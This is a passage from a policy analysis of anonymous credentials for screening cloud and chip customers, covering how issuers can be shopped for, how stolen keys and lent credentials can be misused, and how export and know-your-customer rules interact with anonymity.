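This advantage disappears if there are several issuers to choose from. A company that can apply to five has a 41% chance of finding one that will approve it, and every provider will accept that approval. Issuers paid by the companies they check also have a reason to be lenient. A government that accredits issuers would have to test them with invented customers, as Findley and colleagues tested company agents, and withdraw accreditation from those that fail.

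A thief who steals an issuer's private key can sign credentials for companies that don't exist. If customers gave their names, the provider could check them with the issuer. With anonymous proofs, the provider can't tell forged credentials from real ones, so it has to stop accepting that issuer's key, and every honest customer then needs a new credential. Changing keys often limits the damage, and Porcelli's design replaces them on a fixed schedule partly for this reason.

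### Lent credentials and new owners

A credential doesn't stop Larkfield from acting as a front for somebody else. Tamper-resistant hardware stops a borrower from copying the key but not from asking Larkfield to use it. Porcelli mentions an earlier personhood system, Idena, whose users rented out their keys.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya tried to discourage users from lending credentials by linking all of a user's credentials, so that lending one gives the borrower control of them all. This should deter a person whose credentials include access to a bank account, but it won't deter a shell company that exists only so others can use its credentials, because it has nothing else to lose.

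Price may be a better deterrent. If 24,000 people each charged a hypothetical $10 a month for the use of their personhood credentials, running that many accounts would cost $240,000 a month. That would be a serious obstacle for a petty fraudster, but not for a large AI company.

People can also combine credentials that belong to different holders. Rufini and Visconti tested the EU's reference software and found that it could accept two people's documents as one person's, because nothing in the response tied the documents together. In a chip order, someone could present one company's ownership credential with another company's authority to order. They propose having an issuer confirm in advance that the credentials' keys are in the same device. This uses only standard cryptography, and the verifier can check it in less than a millisecond.

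A change of ownership makes a credential false even though nobody has altered it. If a credential is valid for a year and ownership changes at a random moment, the company keeps a misleading credential for six months on average. With monthly renewal, that falls to about two weeks, as long as the issuer checks the owners again each time. Anonymity makes this problem worse, because a provider that reads that a firm in Hangzhou has bought Larkfield can't act on the news if it doesn't know that Larkfield is its customer.

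### When the law requires a name

Some laws rule out anonymous customers, including the US rules for banks and the Indian rules that AWS follows. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have ruled out anonymous foreign cloud customers. Under such rules, a credential could make a customer's details more reliable, but it couldn't replace them.

The US rule of November 2026 leaves more room for this approach, because its licence test depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A proof that both are in permitted countries would address that test directly. But data centres must also carry out "robust due diligence", which covers smaller ownership stakes from the listed places. An issuer could check for those too and add the result to the credential. The operator would still be relying on the issuer's investigation of a customer it couldn't name. If that investigation proved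 wrong, the operator might have trouble showing that it had not deliberately avoided the facts. A cautious operator would want BIS to confirm that a credential is enough, and it can ask for this in its comments on the rule.
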